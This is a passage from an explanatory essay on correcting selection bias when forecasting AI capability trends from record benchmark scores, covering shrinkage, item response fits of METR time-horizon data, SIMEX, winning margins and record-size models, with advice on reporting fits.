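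Shrinkage underestimates a model that really is exceptional. A model that is truly 15 points above the trend would get an estimate averaging 12 points above it. Berman and colleagues describe this downward bias for a version that pulls every result toward the overall average, and add that the spread is hard to estimate from only a few options. For AI models, shrinking toward the overall average would also flatten a real trend, because it would pull early scores up and recent ones down.

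Moss's 2026 analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is a joint Bayesian fit of this kind. Moss estimated all the parameters together, whereas METR fits the horizons first and then the trend. The analysis uses an item response model, a method educational testers developed to compare students and exam questions. An AI model's chance of success at a task depends on its ability, the task's difficulty and how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Ability follows a trend over time, and difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, though tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

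With a steady exponential trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's 131 days from 2023 onwards. This agreement is only weak evidence against record-value bias in METR's slope. Most of the models METR measured on the new suite had set records at release, so the two fits used nearly the same models.

The shape of the trend mattered much more. Moss's four shapes fit equally well. The table gives the average dates at which three of them reach a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches either.

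| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |

Moss notes that the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats human times as known exactly. METR's November 2026 trend reaches a working month in September 2027, which is earlier than the straight line's interval but within the other two. This favours the steeper curves, but the comparison is uncertain because METR changed its tasks.

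A hierarchical fit also depends on what the forecaster counts as noise. In Moss's fit, one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, had an 80% success horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on randomly chosen tasks of a given length. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the 5-minute figure may reflect errors in task lengths, because METR had only estimated how long a human would take on many tasks, and the fit may have counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Moss thinks this mostly affects the level of the horizon estimates and moves forecast dates by no more than about a year.

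Item response models usually need results for individual questions, which many developers don't publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses overall benchmark scores to place models on a single scale of capability, so it can combine many more benchmarks and follow progress over a longer period. Luck on any one benchmark then has less influence on which model appears best. The drawback is that the method assumes one number can describe a model's ability on all the benchmarks.

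### Adding more noise and working backwards

Simulation and extrapolation, or SIMEX, measures the effect of noise by adding more of it. For a record-only slope, the forecaster adds random own noise to every model's score, picks out the new records and refits the line. The forecaster repeats this many times at several noise levels, plots the average slope against the amount of noise and extends the curve back to zero noise. If λ is the added noise variance as a multiple of the noise variance already in the scores, the original data are at λ = 0 and noise-free data would be at λ = −1.

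METR used SIMEX in 2026 for a different error, the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. It generated 200 noisy datasets at each level, then fitted

noisy horizon / measured horizon = exp(βλ)

and set λ to −1. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference, so applying it would make METR's trend shallower. That change would come from errors in the task lengths, which all models share, and not from selecting lucky records.

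METR's results also show the method's limits. Doubling the noise variance increased Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. When METR's model of success rates used the same slope for every AI model, the correction was only 6%, though the corrected horizon, 7 hours 51 minutes, was nearly the same. The method failed with a more flexible curve because, with enough added noise, the curve sometimes never crossed 50%.

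For record-only slopes, the choice of extrapolation curve can change the corrected estimate. In the earlier calculation for METR's release dates, the line from 2019 was 6% too steep with own noise of half a doubling and 15% too steep with a full doubling. Moving to a full doubling adds three times the original variance, so these results correspond to λ = 0 and λ = 3. Extrapolating to zero noise with a straight line in the variance gives a slope that is still 3% too steep, while a straight line in the standard deviation gives one that is 3% too shallow. Adding noise in several small steps makes the curve easier to see, but the forecaster should still report the range from different extrapolations.

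Unlike the known-slope simulation, SIMEX doesn't require the forecaster to assume a true slope. It does need a good estimate of each score's own noise, as well as the scores of models that didn't set records, because added noise can turn a near miss into a record. Adding noise only to the original record holders would leave out these new records and understate the bias.

### Why a winning margin doesn't remove the luck

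Requiring a new model to beat the record by a clear margin seems like a simpler solution. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that selection had inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 points in early 2026. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that. The paper recommends that developers claim a new state of the art only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation.

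That is a reasonable standard for claiming that one model is better than another, but, as in the drift model, requiring a margin raises the average luck in the scores that qualify. Suppose the record is 60%, equal to its holder's true ability, and a new score has 2 points of noise. The next table shows the results for a better and a worse challenger.

| Rule | Chance that a 59.5% model qualifies | Chance that a 60.5% model qualifies | Average luck when the 60.5% model qualifies |
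|---|---|---|---|
| Any new record | 40% | 60% | 1.3 points |
| Win by at least 2 points | 11% | 23% | 2.7 points |

The margin removes most of the false records, but it doubles the luck in the better model's score when that model qualifies. A forecaster who uses a margin should therefore use it only to choose the models, then score them with new runs on new questions.

Including near misses helps more in estimating a trend than excluding narrow wins does. Gouet and colleagues count results that come within a fixed distance of the record as well as those that beat it. In 69 years of July temperatures in Zaragoza, Spain, they found 7 records, but 17 years that beat the previous record or came within 1°C of it. Earlier studies found that including such near-records improved estimates from data without a trend, and Gouet and colleagues expect the same for data with one. Under Gumbel noise, however,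 near-records tend to occur close together, so error bars that treat them as independent will be too narrow.

### Forecasting the record itself

A forecast of the next record score should include luck. The forecaster should still estimate the trend without selection bias, but then simulate future models with their full spread and noise, using the current record as a floor.

In the ten-model example, the record is 63% and the models aren't improving. If ten more models of the same ability come out, one of them has a 50% chance of beating that record, and the average record afterwards is 63.5%. The line through the three records would instead predict 76.5% by month 20.

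Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, forecast records directly. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and public leaderboards keep long histories of their records. The study used 1,731 records from 25 categories, along with 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. In both, later improvements tended to be smaller. For the benchmarks, the model was

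log(size of the nth improvement) = α + β log n + random error,

with scores in log-odds. Each benchmark had its own α, drawn from a distribution common to all of them, so benchmarks with few records borrowed information from the others. This is another use of shrinkage. The estimate of β was −0.57, which makes the eighth improvement typically about 30% as large as the first.

Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. This comparison favors the model, because every test case was an improvement, so a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong. Their speedrunning test was stricter because the model also had to predict when records would fall. At a horizon of eight weeks, it reduced the error from 3.99% to 3.17%. They did not test predictions of timing for the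 benchmarks.

The forecasts of individual improvements are also very uncertain. The 95% range for the size of an improvement spans a factor of about 54, and about one improvement in 50 should be ten times larger than recent ones. The model doesn't account for sudden changes of pace, although a few of the speedrunning series contain them.

If luck alone produced the records and equally good attempts came at a steady rate, each gap between records would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In both datasets, the gaps instead stayed about the same or grew slowly, so a steady stream of equal attempts can't account for the records. Either real improvement or exponential growth in the number of attempts could explain them, and the records alone don't show which it was.

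### Choosing a method and reporting the fit

The choice depends mainly on what data the forecaster can get.

| Data available | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each question, with many questions | Choose record holders on half, score them on the other half | Weaker choice of models, and errors common to both halves |
| Scores for a large group of similar models | High quantile, or all models if the average is the target | A change in the mix of models |
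| Scores for all models and an estimate of own noise | Hierarchical fit, with SIMEX as a check | Wrong noise estimate, or a real breakthrough mistaken for luck |
| Record scores and a list of the models that fell short | Record likelihood | Missing failures |
| Record scores only | Forecast of the next record | No reliable way to separate progress from luck and extra attempts |

When two methods are possible, the forecaster should run both. If the slopes differ by less than their standard errors, the simpler fit is good enough. If they differ by more, the forecaster should check whether the methods estimate different trends before treating the difference as bias. A line fitted to all models and a line fitted to the strongest models can both be right when the gap between strong and weak models is widening.

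A forecaster who publishes a fit should state which quantity the line measures, which models were included, and whether that rule was chosen before seeing the forecast date. The forecaster should also report how many models were tested, including those that fell short, and whether each score came from one run, an average or the best of several. The report should include the estimate of each score's own noise, how it was obtained, and both the record-only slope and the corrected one. With these figures and the underlying scores, readers who prefer a different noise level or frontier rule can recalculate the forecast date.
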